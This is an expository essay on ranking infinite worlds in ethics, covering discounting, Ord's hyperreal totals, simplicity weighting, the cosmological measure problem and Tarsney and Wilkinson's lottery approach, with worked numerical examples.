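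No explicit ranking that satisfies finite Anonymity could do all this, and discounting violates finite Anonymity. If person 1 has a utility of 1 and everyone else has 0, the discounted total is 1, but it falls to 0.9 if persons 1 and 2 trade places.

People far down the list hardly count. If each person's weight is 90% of the previous person's, everyone after the hundredth person has a combined weight less than 0.0003 times person 1's. It would therefore be better to raise person 1 by 0.0003 than to raise all the infinitely many people after the hundredth from 0 to 1. A slower decline only moves the problem further down the list. At 99% per step, the same is true of everyone after the first 1,300 people.

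Weights could favour people we can identify with a short description, rather than people who are close in time or space. But if the weights add up to a finite number, everyone outside some finite group counts for almost nothing, even combined. Wilkinson grants that discounting is convenient but calls it morally indefensible, because it implies that we should prefer helping our neighbours to helping distant strangers.

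### Whoever is born at a given time

In *Infinite utility*, Jonsson (2021) looks for a way to give people an order and still count whole lives. He proposes comparing "people at times". A person at a time is whoever is born at that time, just as "the winner of next year's race" means whoever wins it. A particular person could perhaps have been born earlier or later, but whoever is born in the tenth period is by definition born then. People at times therefore come in a fixed order.

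Jonsson's argument against comparing particular people extends an example from Parfit to an endless future. If a society conserves a natural resource, everyone has a utility of 2. If it uses the resource up, the people in the first two periods have 3 and everyone afterwards has 1. The choice also affects who has children with whom and when, so the two futures eventually have nobody in common. Jonsson simplifies by assuming one person per period and no overlap at all. Pareto for people can't be used to compare worlds with different people in them. Giving a utility of 0 to those who never exist doesn't help, because infinitely many people exist only if the society conserves the resource, and infinitely many others exist only if it doesn't.

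If we compare the people born in the same period, conservation is better, because the first two people are worse off by 1 and everyone after them is better off by 1. Jonsson justifies this comparison with Parfit's No Difference View, the view that our moral reasoning should not change when a choice affects which people will exist.

Jonsson's view also avoids a problem with adding up utility moment by moment. In a case he adapts from Cain, each person lives for two periods, and each person's second period is the next person's first. The first person has −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64, and so on. The totals for the periods are therefore −2, −4, −16, and so on, all negative. But everyone has a life worth living, so Jonsson can rank this world above one where everyone has 0.

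Ordering people by when they live also makes it possible to rank worlds that person-based views leave incomparable. For example, a future that repeats 2, 2, 1 ranks above one that repeats 1, 1, 2, because its total over every three periods is 5 rather than 4. Alternating would rank above Thinning in the same way if the numbers in the list were periods of birth.

The view still conflicts with Pareto for people, as Jonsson shows with an example from Askell. A freezer contains infinitely many embryos, and an island has room for one person at a time. Living conditions on the island alternate between bad (1) and good (2). If the embryos develop in numerical order, person 1 gets a bad period. If they develop in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 6, and so on, person 1 gets a good period and nobody else is worse off. By Pareto for people, the second order is better, but Jonsson ranks the two equally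 because each period goes equally well in both.

He thinks this verdict is defensible, since it shouldn't matter which embryo develops first. He adds that people who object to ranking worlds by order are now letting order matter, but they do so only because it makes person 1's life better. Jonsson's view goes against people's interests in a way that is harder to defend. If conditions were good only in every fourth period, the embryos could still develop in an order that left some people better off than before and nobody worse off. Jonsson would rank that future lower, so he faces the same objection that Wilkinson faces with the dancers.

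Jonsson admits that his framework is idealised, and that he would need a more flexible notion of a person at a time even to compare two futures where births happen a second earlier in one than in the other. The framework also wouldn't help with infinitely many people all born at the same moment, because their times of birth wouldn't put them in any order.

### Infinite totals as numbers

Ord gives each world a value of its own, even when its total is infinite. In the usual theory, a sum is the number its running totals approach, or infinity if they grow without limit. Ord instead keeps the whole sequence of running totals and treats it as a number.

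| World | Utilities | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| Everyone has 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| Person 1 has 0, everyone else has 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |

In this number system, an ordinary number such as 7 is the sequence 7, 7, 7, …, and ω is the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. We add, subtract and multiply entry by entry, so doubling ω gives 2, 4, 6, …, and subtracting 1 from ω gives 0, 1, 2, …. Sequences that agree from some point onwards are the same number.

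Finite changes therefore count, however large the rest of the world is. If everyone has 1 and a billion people fall to −100, the value drops from ω to ω − 101 billion. Under the fourth rule in the forum post, *Infinite ethics comparisons*, this loss didn't matter. If everyone gains 1, the value increases by ω. The idea is older than Ord's paper. He suggested it to Nick Bostrom in 2004, and Marcus Pivato explored it in a 2008 working paper.

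Comparison is harder when the running totals keep switching between positive and negative. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …, positive in the odd places and negative in the even ones. To say whether this sum is above or below zero, we have to decide which sets of places count as "large". A set that leaves out only finitely many places must be large. For any set of places, either that set or the set of remaining places must be large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set must also be large, and so must the overlap of any two large sets.

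A complete collection of such choices is called a free ultrafilter. The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the ultrafilter counts the set of odd places as large, and −ω/2 if it counts the set of even places as large. Whether this world is better or worse than one where everyone has 0 therefore depends on the ultrafilter. Mathematicians need the axiom of choice to prove that a free ultrafilter exists, and Ord says that no finite description can specify one, so nobody could tell us which one they were using.

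Ord prefers to accept only claims that hold for every ultrafilter. This gives the same ranking as the older overtaking criterion, under which one world is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead of the other's. He says that people who only want a ranking might as well use that criterion. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, notes that one can make the hyperreal approach match any plausible rule for adding up value by changing how many places a world has to lead in. So hyperreals let us say how much better one world is than another, but they don't determine the order in which to add people up.

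Ord distinguishes an infinite set of persons with their own utilities from an infinite space with utility spread through it. He admits that he "can't see how to apply the hyperreal method to the former", which is the case of interchangeable people. For space, he adds up the utility inside a growing sphere, much as expansionism does, but he needs a special point to start from, and physicists don't generally think the universe has one.

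The result can depend on where we start counting. Suppose one person stands at each whole-number position along a line, with a utility of 1 to the right of position 0, −1 to the left of it, and 0 at position 0. Counting outwards from position 0 gives a total of 0. Counting from position 1 gives 2, and from position −1 gives −2. Wilkinson's simple rule ranks two worlds only if every starting point gives the same ranking, so it would not compare this world with one where everyone has 0.

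One of Ord's examples shows how much his method depends on position. In one universe, 99% of the people on every planet are happy and 1% are miserable. In another, 1% are happy and 99% are miserable. Pairing people off gives the same number of happy people in both. Ord's method makes the first universe infinitely better, which is surely what most people would say. But the first universe has infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable people, so they could change planets until every planet had 99 miserable people for every happy one. If moving didn't affect anyone's happiness, the universe would then be infinitely worse by Ord's method, even though no one's life had got worse.

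### Reactions to Ord's proposal

Ord's paper came out in September 2025, and bloggers discussed it the following year. Elias Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, wrote that it had eased his fear of "infinitarian paralysis", the worry that no finite act could make an infinite world better or worse. It still bothered him that rearranging infinitely many people changes the value of a world, and that moving the starting point does too. He later decided that both were drawbacks that come with no longer measuring infinite groups by pairing off their members. Ord told him in an email that mathematics education has made pairing off seem more natural than it should in this context.

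Schmied is right that the two problems have the same source, but that doesn't make them harmless. Besides being a mathematical habit, pairing off expresses the idea that it doesn't matter who gets which life.

One reader objected that, on Ord's view, we might improve the world by making everyone worse off and moving people around. Another called the dependence on order "a serious problem" and compared the utilities 1, −1, 2, −2, … with −1, 1, −2, 2, …. The running totals are 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, … and −1, 0, −2, 0, −3, 0, …. If the odd places are large, the first world is infinitely better. If the even places are large, the two worlds tie. Adding a person with a utility of 0 at the front of both lists moves every total along by one place, which swaps these verdicts. Ord's cautious approach softens the objection, because it implies only that the first world is at least as good, with or without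 the extra person. But it still gives the first world an advantage merely because its good lives come earlier.

Scott Alexander thought that the proposal solved some problems and created others, and he singled out the arbitrary choice of ultrafilter (quoted in a Marginal Revolution post, also called *On infinite ethics*, August 2026). That seems a smaller problem than the choice of order, which Ord can't avoid. He can avoid choosing an ultrafilter by leaving some worlds unranked.

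### If we only had the names

Suppose we have to decide about Wilkinson's firing line before seeing it. We have only two infinite lists of names, one for the people who will die under each option, and each list has infinitely many names that aren't on the other. This is the original problem of interchangeable people, and none of these views can solve it without more information. Then we learn where everyone is standing, and that the second list contains every fifth person in the line. Under expansionism, we should now choose the second list. If the same people had lined up differently, we might have had to choose the first, even though each option would kill the same people as before.

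Someone who thinks the line settles the matter will hold that people in a universe with space and time are never really interchangeable. They could then answer the question the commenter left open by saying that we don't need preferences over worlds of interchangeable people, because ours isn't one. Someone who thinks the line is irrelevant will regard the people in it as interchangeable wherever they stand, and will think that Wilkinson, Jonsson and Ord have answered a different question.

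Wilkinson's argument shows that we can't consistently prioritize places in the firing line case and people in the dance case, tempting as that is, unless we give up transitivity, let it matter which particular people are involved, or deny that the same people could have stood somewhere else.

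## Is predicting one's own experience the same problem?

The commenter on *Infinite ethics comparisons* guessed that predicting one's own experience in an infinite world is equivalent to ranking such worlds. Physicists have worked on a version of the prediction problem for decades, so if the guess is right, ethicists might be able to use their work.

### Equal chances

Suppose the people in an infinite world are numbered, and one of them doesn't know her own number. If nothing distinguishes the people, she should be equally likely to be any of them. Ordinary probabilities don't allow this. If her chance of being each person is one in a trillion, her chances of being the first two trillion people add up to 2, and no probability can be higher than 1. With any smaller chance above 0, the total still passes 1 once enough people are included. If the chance is 0 for each person, the total is 0,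 although she is certainly one of these people.

Some people respond that nothing infinite really exists, but *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) answers that the set of possibilities is still infinite. It also reports the response that nobody is ever completely ignorant, so a real state of knowledge either favours some possibilities or covers only finitely many. That response doesn't help here, because interchangeable people give us no reason to favour some over others.

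We could give up on individual chances and ask what share of the people have a certain experience, but if there are infinitely many people, the answer can depend on the order in which we count them. The physicist Alan Guth, quoted by Quanta Magazine (2014), gives the example that two-headed cows are rarer than one-headed cows in a single universe, but an infinitely branching multiverse contains infinitely many of both. We can list every cow exactly once by repeating a pattern of 99 one-headed cows and one two-headed cow, in which case 1% of the cows have two heads. If we repeat a pattern of 99 two-headed cows and one one-headed cow instead, the list still includes every cow exactly once, but 99% have two heads.

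Positions in space don't always help, because the share of people who are happy can depend on the shape of the region in which we count them. Suppose people are spread evenly over a plane, and only those within five degrees of due north, south, east or west of some central point are happy. In a circle centered on that point, 11% of the people are happy, however large the circle. In a square with the same center, the figure is about 9% if its sides face the four directions and 16% if its corners point in those directions. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, discusses a similar case from Arntzenius and Dorr and prefers circles, because physics gives no reason to privilege the directions of a square.

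But circles can fail too. Gunter describes a universe of alternating populated and empty rings, each with as much area as everything inside it. As a circle grows, the population density inside it keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. If we fill the populated rings with happy people and the empty ones with miserable people, the share of happy people swings in the same way. Gunter thinks our universe is very unlikely to be structured like this.

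In slides for a 2013 talk, Pruss concludes that if infinitely many people observe something and infinitely many don't, nobody can say more about their own chance of observing it than that it lies between 0 and 1. He points out that this affects everyday predictions as well as cosmology. In a large enough universe, infinitely many people just like you put the kettle on and see it boil, and infinitely many others see it freeze.

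### Giving up infinite sums

Ordinary probabilities are countably additive. If infinitely many possibilities exclude one another and can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the chance that one of them is true is the sum of their chances. A finitely additive probability has to obey this rule only for finitely many possibilities, so it can give each person and every finite group a chance of 0, the odd-numbered people together a chance of 1/2, and the whole population a chance of 1.

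This treats individuals alike, but it can't do the same for groups. If we divide the population into three infinite groups, a permutation can turn any of them into any other. So if permutations never change a group's chance, each group has a chance of 1/3, and the first two combined have a chance of 2/3. But a permutation can also turn those two combined into the third, so 2/3 would have to equal 1/3. The same argument applies if we use Ord's hyperreal numbers to give each person an infinitely small chance of 1/ω. In both systems, something besides the people has to determine which infinite groups are likelier.

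Nobody could fully describe a finitely additive probability that gives each person a chance of 0 and assigns a probability to every group of people. As with free ultrafilters, proving that one exists requires some form of the axiom of choice.

These probabilities also lead to strange bets. Suppose two people don't know their numbers, and whoever has the higher number wins $100. If the first player looks and sees that she is person 8 million, only finitely many numbers are lower, so she gives herself no chance of winning. She would pay $99 to swap numbers with the other player. She would do the same whatever number she saw, and so would the other player. Before looking, each of them knows that looking will make them certain of losing, yet one of them will win. Ordinary probabilities rule this out through a property called conglomerability, which means that if an event would have the same probability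 whatever one learned from looking, it already has that probability.

### The same difficulty in physics

Inflation is the theory that the very early universe grew exponentially for a split second. In many versions, inflation ends in some regions, which become universes like ours, while the space between them keeps expanding and producing more regions forever. In Guth's words, quoted in *Quantum Mechanics, Gravity, and the Multiverse* (2012), "anything that can happen will happen", and it will happen infinitely many times. Physicists therefore can't work out the chance of an event by counting how often it happens. They need a measure, which is a rule that gives weights to regions or observers. The measure problem is the question of which measure to use.

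An obvious method is to count only what happens before some cutoff time and then move the cutoff later and later. Suppose the number of new regions doubles every minute, and in every region event A happens at the start and event B a minute later. Each region has exactly one A and one B. But there are always about twice as many As as Bs before the cutoff, because half of all the regions so far are less than a minute old, so A gets a probability of 2/3. With a different clock, on which the number of new regions doubled twice between A and B, A would get 4/5. *Quantum Mechanics, Gravity, and the Multiverse* objects to the method on similar grounds, because "equal time" is arbitrary in an inflating universe and the predictions are extremely sensitive to how it is chosen.

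In the example, everyone who sees A will see B a minute later, but only about half of them have seen B before any given cutoff. Some physicists have argued that cutoff measures make sense only if time really ends at the cutoff. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, reply that time can go on forever if we define the probabilities as limits. The probabilities are then consistent, but they still depend on the choice of clock.

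*Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) sets out axioms that a sensible measure should satisfy. Some types of eternal inflation have measures that satisfy them, but the paper finds all of these measures unacceptable for other reasons. Freivogel's review *Making predictions in the multiverse* (2011) is more hopeful. It reports that several measures had turned out to be equivalent, and that physicists had ruled out others because they conflicted with observation. According to *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025), most approaches now lead to similar conclusions, although the problem is not fully solved. Janssen's *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) still calls it unsolved.

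*Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation* (2022) argues that the competing approaches amount to different prior probabilities for when inflation started and in what state. If so, physicists avoid the problem of equal chances by giving regions unequal chances. They can do this because regions differ in age and history, whereas interchangeable people differ only in their names.

### One set of weights for both questions

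The commenter's idea works well if we have a measure that gives every person a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Our chance of having a certain experience is then the total weight of everyone who has it. To rank worlds, we multiply each person's utility by their weight and add the results. Like discounting, this gives a complete ranking if utilities stay within a finite range, and it satisfies Pareto but breaks even finite Anonymity. Any choice of weights breaks finite Anonymity, because infinitely many positive weights that add up to 1 can't all be equal.

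We can also derive predictions from a ranking. In the earlier discounting example, each person's weight is 90% of the previous person's, and the weights add up to 10. If we divide them by 10 and treat them as probabilities, someone who doesn't know her number has a 53% chance of a good life in Alternating and a 32% chance in Thinning.

Without weights, the same incomparability arises in both problems. If the only utilities are 0 and 1, each world picks out a group of people, those with utility 1, so a ranking of worlds can be read as a ranking of groups by how likely one is to belong to them. Pareto then means that adding people to a group makes it likelier. Permutation Invariance means that relabelling everyone never changes which of two groups is likelier. The proof that the odd-numbered and even-numbered worlds are incomparable therefore also shows that we can't call having an odd number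 more likely than, less likely than, or as likely as having an even one. This strongly supports the commenter's "equivalently", at least for anyone who accepts both principles as principles about likelihood.

### Weighting people by how easy they are to describe

A measure needs some basis for its weights, and one candidate is simplicity. The universal distribution gives short descriptions more probability than long ones. If a coin toss determines each bit of a computer program, a particular 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so outputs that have short programs are more likely. UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", applies this to the question of who one is, so that under UDASSA one is more likely to be an observer whom a short program can pick out.

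Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* discusses the corresponding moral view, on which we add up everyone's utility but give more weight to people who are easier to specify. Carlsmith had heard this view from people in the San Francisco Bay Area but couldn't find it written up.

In a simple model, we describe each person by writing their number in binary. The computer uses zeros at the front to determine how many digits to read. Each extra bit halves a person's weight.

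| Persons | Descriptions | Bits | Weight of each | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 010, 011 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 00100 to 00111 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 0001000 to 0001111 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

The weights add up to 1. Alternating has a value of 0.75 and Thinning about 0.68, and these are also the chances of a good life in each.

The result depends on which computer is used. Suppose another computer has the previous section's reordered row built in, where Thinning looked like Alternating and Alternating looked like Thinning. Then "010" still picks out person 2, but "00101" picks out person 6 instead of person 5. Thinning now gets 0.75 and Alternating 0.68. With the real universal distribution, any computer can imitate any other by running a program of some fixed length, so changing computers can raise or lower a weight by at most a fixed factor.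 But that factor can be enormous, and even a small one can reverse a close ranking. Nobody can calculate the exact weights, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output.

Carlsmith objects that utilities can grow as fast as the weights shrink. Suppose person 1 has a utility of 2, persons 2 and 3 have 8 each, the next four have 32 each, and so on. Each person adds 1 to the value of the world, so the value is infinite. It would still be infinite if everyone had a million times as much utility, so the rule would no longer satisfy Pareto. One could reply that a momentary experience can't contain unlimited pleasure, or that experiences become harder to specify as they get better. Carlsmith thinks these replies deny the hypothetical instead of handling it.

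The forum post's worlds avoid this objection because their utilities stay within a finite range. But the ranking then relies on the assumption that value is bounded. Predictions don't need this assumption because a person either has an experience or doesn't, so the probability of having it can't exceed 1.

Carlsmith also objects that this view places great value on moving people around, even in a finite world. Suppose only four people exist, each with a utility of 1. With the weights in the table, moving them from rooms 100–103 to rooms 1–4 would raise the world's value from about 0.0005 to 0.78 without improving anyone's life. He adds that a few people's happiness could outweigh infinite suffering. The weights in his example have an infinite sum, but the objection applies equally to weights with a finite sum, like those in the table. There, person 1 has as much weight as everyone else combined,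 so a world where she has a utility of 1 and everyone else has −1 counts as exactly as good as one where everyone has 0.

### Imagining that one will be born

*A system of infinite ethics*, a forum post, proposes ranking universes directly by a prediction of your own satisfaction with life. The prediction assumes you know only that you will be an agent in a given universe, not which agent, in what circumstances or with what values. The higher your expected satisfaction, the better the universe. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, so no universe can have an infinite value.

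The first reply to the post objects that this requires picking a random person from an infinite population. Suppose a separate coin flip decides whether each person is happy. In one universe the coin lands on "happy" 99.9% of the time, and in another it does so 0.1% of the time. Both universes will almost certainly contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy people, so we could rearrange either one into the other. A random person would then need to have both a 99.9% chance and a 0.1% chance of being happy.

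The proposer answers that one can make decisions without knowing all the probabilities. Circumstances such as "living in an Earth-like world with someone just like you" have a finite description, so the chance of ending up in them is above zero. An act that improves life in such circumstances therefore raises the value of the universe.

This suggests that the proposal relies on something like weighting by simplicity, with weights for kinds of circumstances instead of individual people. But infinitely many people could live in circumstances that fit the same description, some happy and others unhappy, and we would still need to know what share are happy. The post also holds that one agent's causal effects generally can't change the value of a universe, so an act has to matter through similar agents elsewhere who make the same choice. That would make sense if each individual had zero weight,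 but if each had a positive weight, helping a single person would be enough to change the universe's value.

### Where prediction and value come apart

Probabilities have to add up to 1, so using them as moral weights gives an average. When the population is fixed, using the average instead of the total makes little difference to how worlds are ranked. But suppose ten people each have a utility of 5 and we can add ten more, each with a utility of 4. If you are equally likely to be anyone who exists, your expected utility falls from 5 to 4.5, while total utility rises from 50 to 90. Someone who thinks adding good lives makes a world better won't accept the average as a measure of how good the world is.

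Bad lives make the problem worse. Carlsmith imagines a world of infinitely many people at −1 and asks whether we may add infinitely many more at −1. He thinks this would clearly be bad for the people we create. Yet whatever probabilities we assign to being each person, the expected utility is −1 both before and after. A defender of weighted totals can avoid this by giving each possible person a moral weight that doesn't depend on who else exists. To make predictions, though, she would have to divide these weights by the total weight of the people who exist. She could still use one measure for both ethics and prediction, but with a different formula for each.

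We can also accept a weight as a probability without accepting it as a measure of moral importance. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* weights regions by the volume that can support life. A physicist who uses these weights to predict what we will observe needn't care less about someone who lives in a small region. Conversely, parents may give their own children's interests extra weight without thinking themselves especially likely to be those children.

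The difference also affects bets. Suppose only persons 1 and 2 wake up in identical rooms, and each is offered a bet that pays $10 if they are person 1 and loses $20 if they are person 2. With the weights in the table, each assigns an 80% chance to being person 1, so each expects to gain $4 and accepts. Together they lose $10, so anyone who cares equally about both would want them to refuse.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, objects to mixing the two roles. Many anthropic arguments treat you as a random member of a reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent observers. Neal thinks that the choice of class "reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything", and so shouldn't affect beliefs about facts. He proposes using everything we remember as evidence and asking how likely each theory makes it that someone with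 exactly those memories exists. This requires no reference class and no weights for people. But any theory on which the universe is infinite and varied enough makes it almost certain that such a person exists, so the method can't distinguish between theories of this kind. Neal therefore sets aside universes large enough to contain exact duplicates when he addresses the main puzzles, and treats infinite ones separately. In smaller universes, at least, we could use his method to predict our experiences without deciding whether a world with more happy people is better.

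Physicists can also test a measure against observation, which moral philosophers can't do. Freivogel's review describes measures that failed because they made wrong predictions about what we observe. If someone says that person 1 matters four times as much as person 2, no observation will prove her wrong. We could reject her weights because they imply something unacceptable about particular cases, but then we would be relying on moral judgements we already had.

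A weight of 0 is also easier to accept in prediction than in ethics. A dart can hit an exact point on a board even though the chance of hitting that point was 0, so it isn't absurd to give each person in an infinite world a chance of 0 of being you. But if we use a finitely additive probability of this kind to rank worlds, a world where a billion people flourish ranks equally with one where they live in torment, as long as everyone else fares the same.

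## Do real decisions require ranking infinite worlds?

If we add up value in the ordinary way, a finite harm also makes no difference to the totals in a world that already holds infinitely many good and bad lives. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls a world canonically infinite if it contains infinitely many things, such as lives, experiences or whole societies, that are each good by at least some fixed positive amount, and infinitely many others that are each bad by at least that amount. Preventing a famine removes a finite amount of suffering, but in the usual arithmetic of infinite sizes, an infinite amount minus a finite one is the same infinite amount. So a canonically infinite world holds just as much good and just as much bad whether we prevent the famine or cause it.

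This is the infinitarian paralysis that worried Schmied, and it affects more than total utilitarians. One famine doesn't change the average utility of infinitely many people, or a total that gives extra weight to the worst off. People who also recognise special duties to their families keep those duties but lose any reason based on total well-being. Being unsure whether our world is canonically infinite doesn't help either, because any probability above zero makes the expected amounts of good and bad infinite whatever we do.

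Bostrom points out that someone deciding only for herself can decline Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinitely good eternity in heaven justifies any finite sacrifice. She can conclude that she doesn't want heaven infinitely much. People who believe that a world's value is the sum of the values of its parts can't do this, because the value is infinite under their theory however they feel about it. This distinction matters here because the commenter on the forum post asked about preferences. Paralysis follows from a theory of value, and a person without such a theory can prefer that the famine doesn't happen.

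### Subtracting before adding

The main reply to Bostrom is that we should compare the two worlds person by person before adding anything up. Suppose a rescuer can save either five people or one, and each of the six will have a utility of 1 if saved and 0 if not. Everyone else fares the same either way. For each person, we subtract their utility if the one is saved from their utility if the five are saved. This gives 1 for each of the five, −1 for the one, and 0 for everybody else. These differences sum to 4, so saving the five is better. We don't need to know how many other people exist or how happy they are.

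Whether this method gives an answer depends on the total gains and the total losses. If both totals are finite, we subtract the losses from the gains. If only one is infinite, it decides the comparison. If both are infinite, the sum of differences depends on the order of addition, so it has no definite value and the method leaves the worlds unranked. For example, with infinitely many gains of 1 and infinitely many losses of 1, alternating between them keeps the running total at 0 or 1, but taking two gains for every loss makes it grow without limit.

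The method can still work when infinitely many people are affected. Suppose that in the first world person 1 has a utility of 1 and everyone else has 0, and in the second the utilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Person 1 is better off by 1/2 in the first world, and everyone else is worse off by a total of 1/2, so the worlds are equally good.

Few theorists object to ranking worlds in this way when the sum has a value. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, know of only three proposals for extending additive theories to infinite worlds that don't imply this ranking, and all three violate Pareto.

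### Why we can't expect much more

When utilities are only 0 or 1, the sum of differences makes every comparison that Pareto and Permutation Invariance allow. Goodman and Lederman proved a similar theorem for worlds with any finite number of utility levels, but they needed a third axiom, Quasi-Independence. Suppose we average each person's utility in world *w* with their utility in a third world, and then average *v* with that same third world. Quasi-Independence requires that if *w* is at least as good as *v*, the average from *w* is at least as good as the average from *v*. The averages can be weighted, as long as the weights are the same for both.

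The theorem shows that the sum of differences satisfies all three axioms and counts one world as at least as good as another whenever any other ranking that satisfies them does. Two of these worlds are therefore incomparable whenever infinitely many people are better off in the first and infinitely many others are better off in the second, even if the gains look much bigger than the losses.

For example, suppose everyone belongs to one of four infinite groups. Each person in the first group gains 2 from *v* to *w*, and everyone else loses 1.

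| World | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *v* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of four versions of *w* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of four versions of *v* | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Suppose *w* is at least as good as *v*. By Permutation Invariance, this remains true if group 2, 3 or 4 takes group 1's place in both worlds. This gives us four comparisons, and in each the version of *w* is at least as good as the version of *v*. By Quasi-Independence, we can average them, so a world where everyone has 1/2 would be at least as good as one where everyone has 3/4. This contradicts Pareto, so *w* is not at least as good as *v*.

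Now suppose *v* is at least as good as *w*. We can treat groups 2 to 4 as a single infinite group, swap it with group 1, and average the two comparisons. Everyone then has 1/2 in the average of *v* and 1 in the average of *w*. This again contradicts Pareto, so the worlds are incomparable.

Without Quasi-Independence, *w* could be better. Goodman and Lederman describe a ranking that satisfies the other two axioms and favours *w* because any finite group of winners gains more than an equally large group of losers loses. The forum post's fourth rule relied on a similar comparison of gains and losses per person.

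A respectable reason to reject Quasi-Independence is that it leaves no room for caring about equality. If everyone else is unaffected, the sum of differences makes giving two people 1 and 0 exactly as good as giving them 0 and 1. Quasi-Independence implies that these options remain equally good when we average each with the second, so giving both people 1/2 must be exactly as good as giving them 0 and 1. Goodman and Lederman accept that their axiom excludes egalitarian views and present it as a starting point.

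The theorem also fails if a single world can contain infinitely many utility levels. Suppose infinitely many people gain 1 each, while others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The total gain and total loss are both infinite, so the sum of differences is undefined. Goodman and Lederman found a ranking that satisfies all three axioms and counts this change as an improvement. The ranking favours every change that the forum post called an unambiguous gain, so that part of the post is consistent with Pareto, although the post's rules are not. Goodman and Lederman leave open whether a largest ranking exists for such worlds.

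### The case for a finite reach

This incomparability would not be a problem for an agent whose choices affect only finitely many people, because the gains and losses would both have finite totals. Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue in *What is the upper limit of value?* that our decisions can create only a finite amount of value unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The speed of light limits economic growth. The physics of information, together with physical beings' limited ability to value outcomes, sets a far higher but still finite limit on value more broadly.

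In *Limits to Value*, an early version of the same paper, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) assume that there is one universe to consider, nothing can travel faster than light, and nobody can escape thermodynamic limits. Cosmologists disagree about whether the universe is finite, but Sandberg and Manheim hold that the part we can reach is finite under all the main proposals.

Tarsney and Wilkinson reach a similar conclusion about most everyday choices. They think the evidence for infinitely many lives in our causal future is much weaker than the evidence for infinitely many in the universe as a whole. In the standard picture, the universe approaches heat death, a state in which life as we know it is impossible, and light can travel only a limited distance before then.

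However, life might not end there, because some versions of the leading cosmological model imply that random fluctuations will go on producing brains (called Boltzmann brains), civilisations and even galaxies forever. Small changes in gravity or in electric fields could affect which fluctuations occur, so raising a hand today might change infinitely many later lives. Knutzen reports in *Every History* that Eric Schwitzgebel and Jacob Barandes go further. They argue that if the universe is infinite, nearly any act, even taking a breath, will eventually have nearly every kind of effect somewhere.

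Tarsney and Wilkinson deal with such effects by comparing lotteries instead of worlds. For each person and each utility level, they calculate how much our choice changes the probability that the person ends up at that level. They multiply this change by the level and add up the results. As before, the sum must not depend on the order of addition.

Suppose we can save a child, and a separate coin toss decides how well each of infinitely many future people fares. If we save the child, a future person gets 1 on heads and 0 on tails. If we don't, the person gets 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Our choice changes the life of each of these people, but each has a 50% chance of a good life either way. Their terms in the sum are therefore all 0, so saving the child is better. The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains, because we have no evidence that raising a hand makes any particular brain more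 likely.

The coin example also suggests that an agent could choose well using preferences between lotteries that don't rest on any preference between the resulting worlds. Saving the child will almost certainly make infinitely many people better off and infinitely many others worse off. So we can be nearly certain that the world where we save the child and the world where we don't will be incomparable, and still rank the acts clearly. This may seem odd to anyone who thinks an act can be better only if it leads to something better.

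### Infinite effects that we can predict

So far we have assumed that we can't predict how our choices will affect infinitely many people. Carlsmith considers how this might be false, as do Tarsney and Wilkinson. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or build computers that carry out infinitely many steps in a finite time and could simulate infinitely many minds. Anything that made humanity more likely to survive the next century would then also make these infinite populations more likely to exist.

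Tarsney and Wilkinson work through five examples to find out where their method fails. In each, our choice changes the prospects of an infinite population.

| What our choice does | Can we rank the options? |
|---|---|
| Raises the chance that the population exists from 50% to 51%, with everyone at 1 | Yes |
| Raises the chance that everyone is at 2 from 5% to 5.1%, and lowers the chance that everyone is at 1 from 5% to 4.9% | Yes, with an adjustment |
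| Raises the chance that the population exists from 50% to 51%, with utilities 1, −1, 1, −1, … | No |
| Changes which people make up a population with infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at −1 | No |
| Raises the chance of utilities 2, 6, 2, 6, … from 50% to 51%, and lowers the chance of 3, 4, 3, 4, … from 50% to 49% | No |

The second example is harder than it looks because each person contributes a positive term for the higher chance of 2 and a negative term for the lower chance of 1. There are infinitely many of both, so the order of addition matters. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring every utility from a baseline world where everyone has 1. The negative terms then become 0, leaving only the positive terms.

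No baseline helps with the last three. A ranking that uses positions could handle the fifth, because each neighbouring pair totals 8 in the first pattern and 7 in the second. But if the people are interchangeable, the choice benefits one infinite group at the expense of another. In the authors' example, we might face a choice like this if we could affect how much future societies dislike inequality.

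Anonymity is the principle that any two populations that look exactly alike are equally good. It contradicts Pareto, so anyone who accepts Pareto can't call the options in the fourth example equally good just because the two populations look exactly alike.

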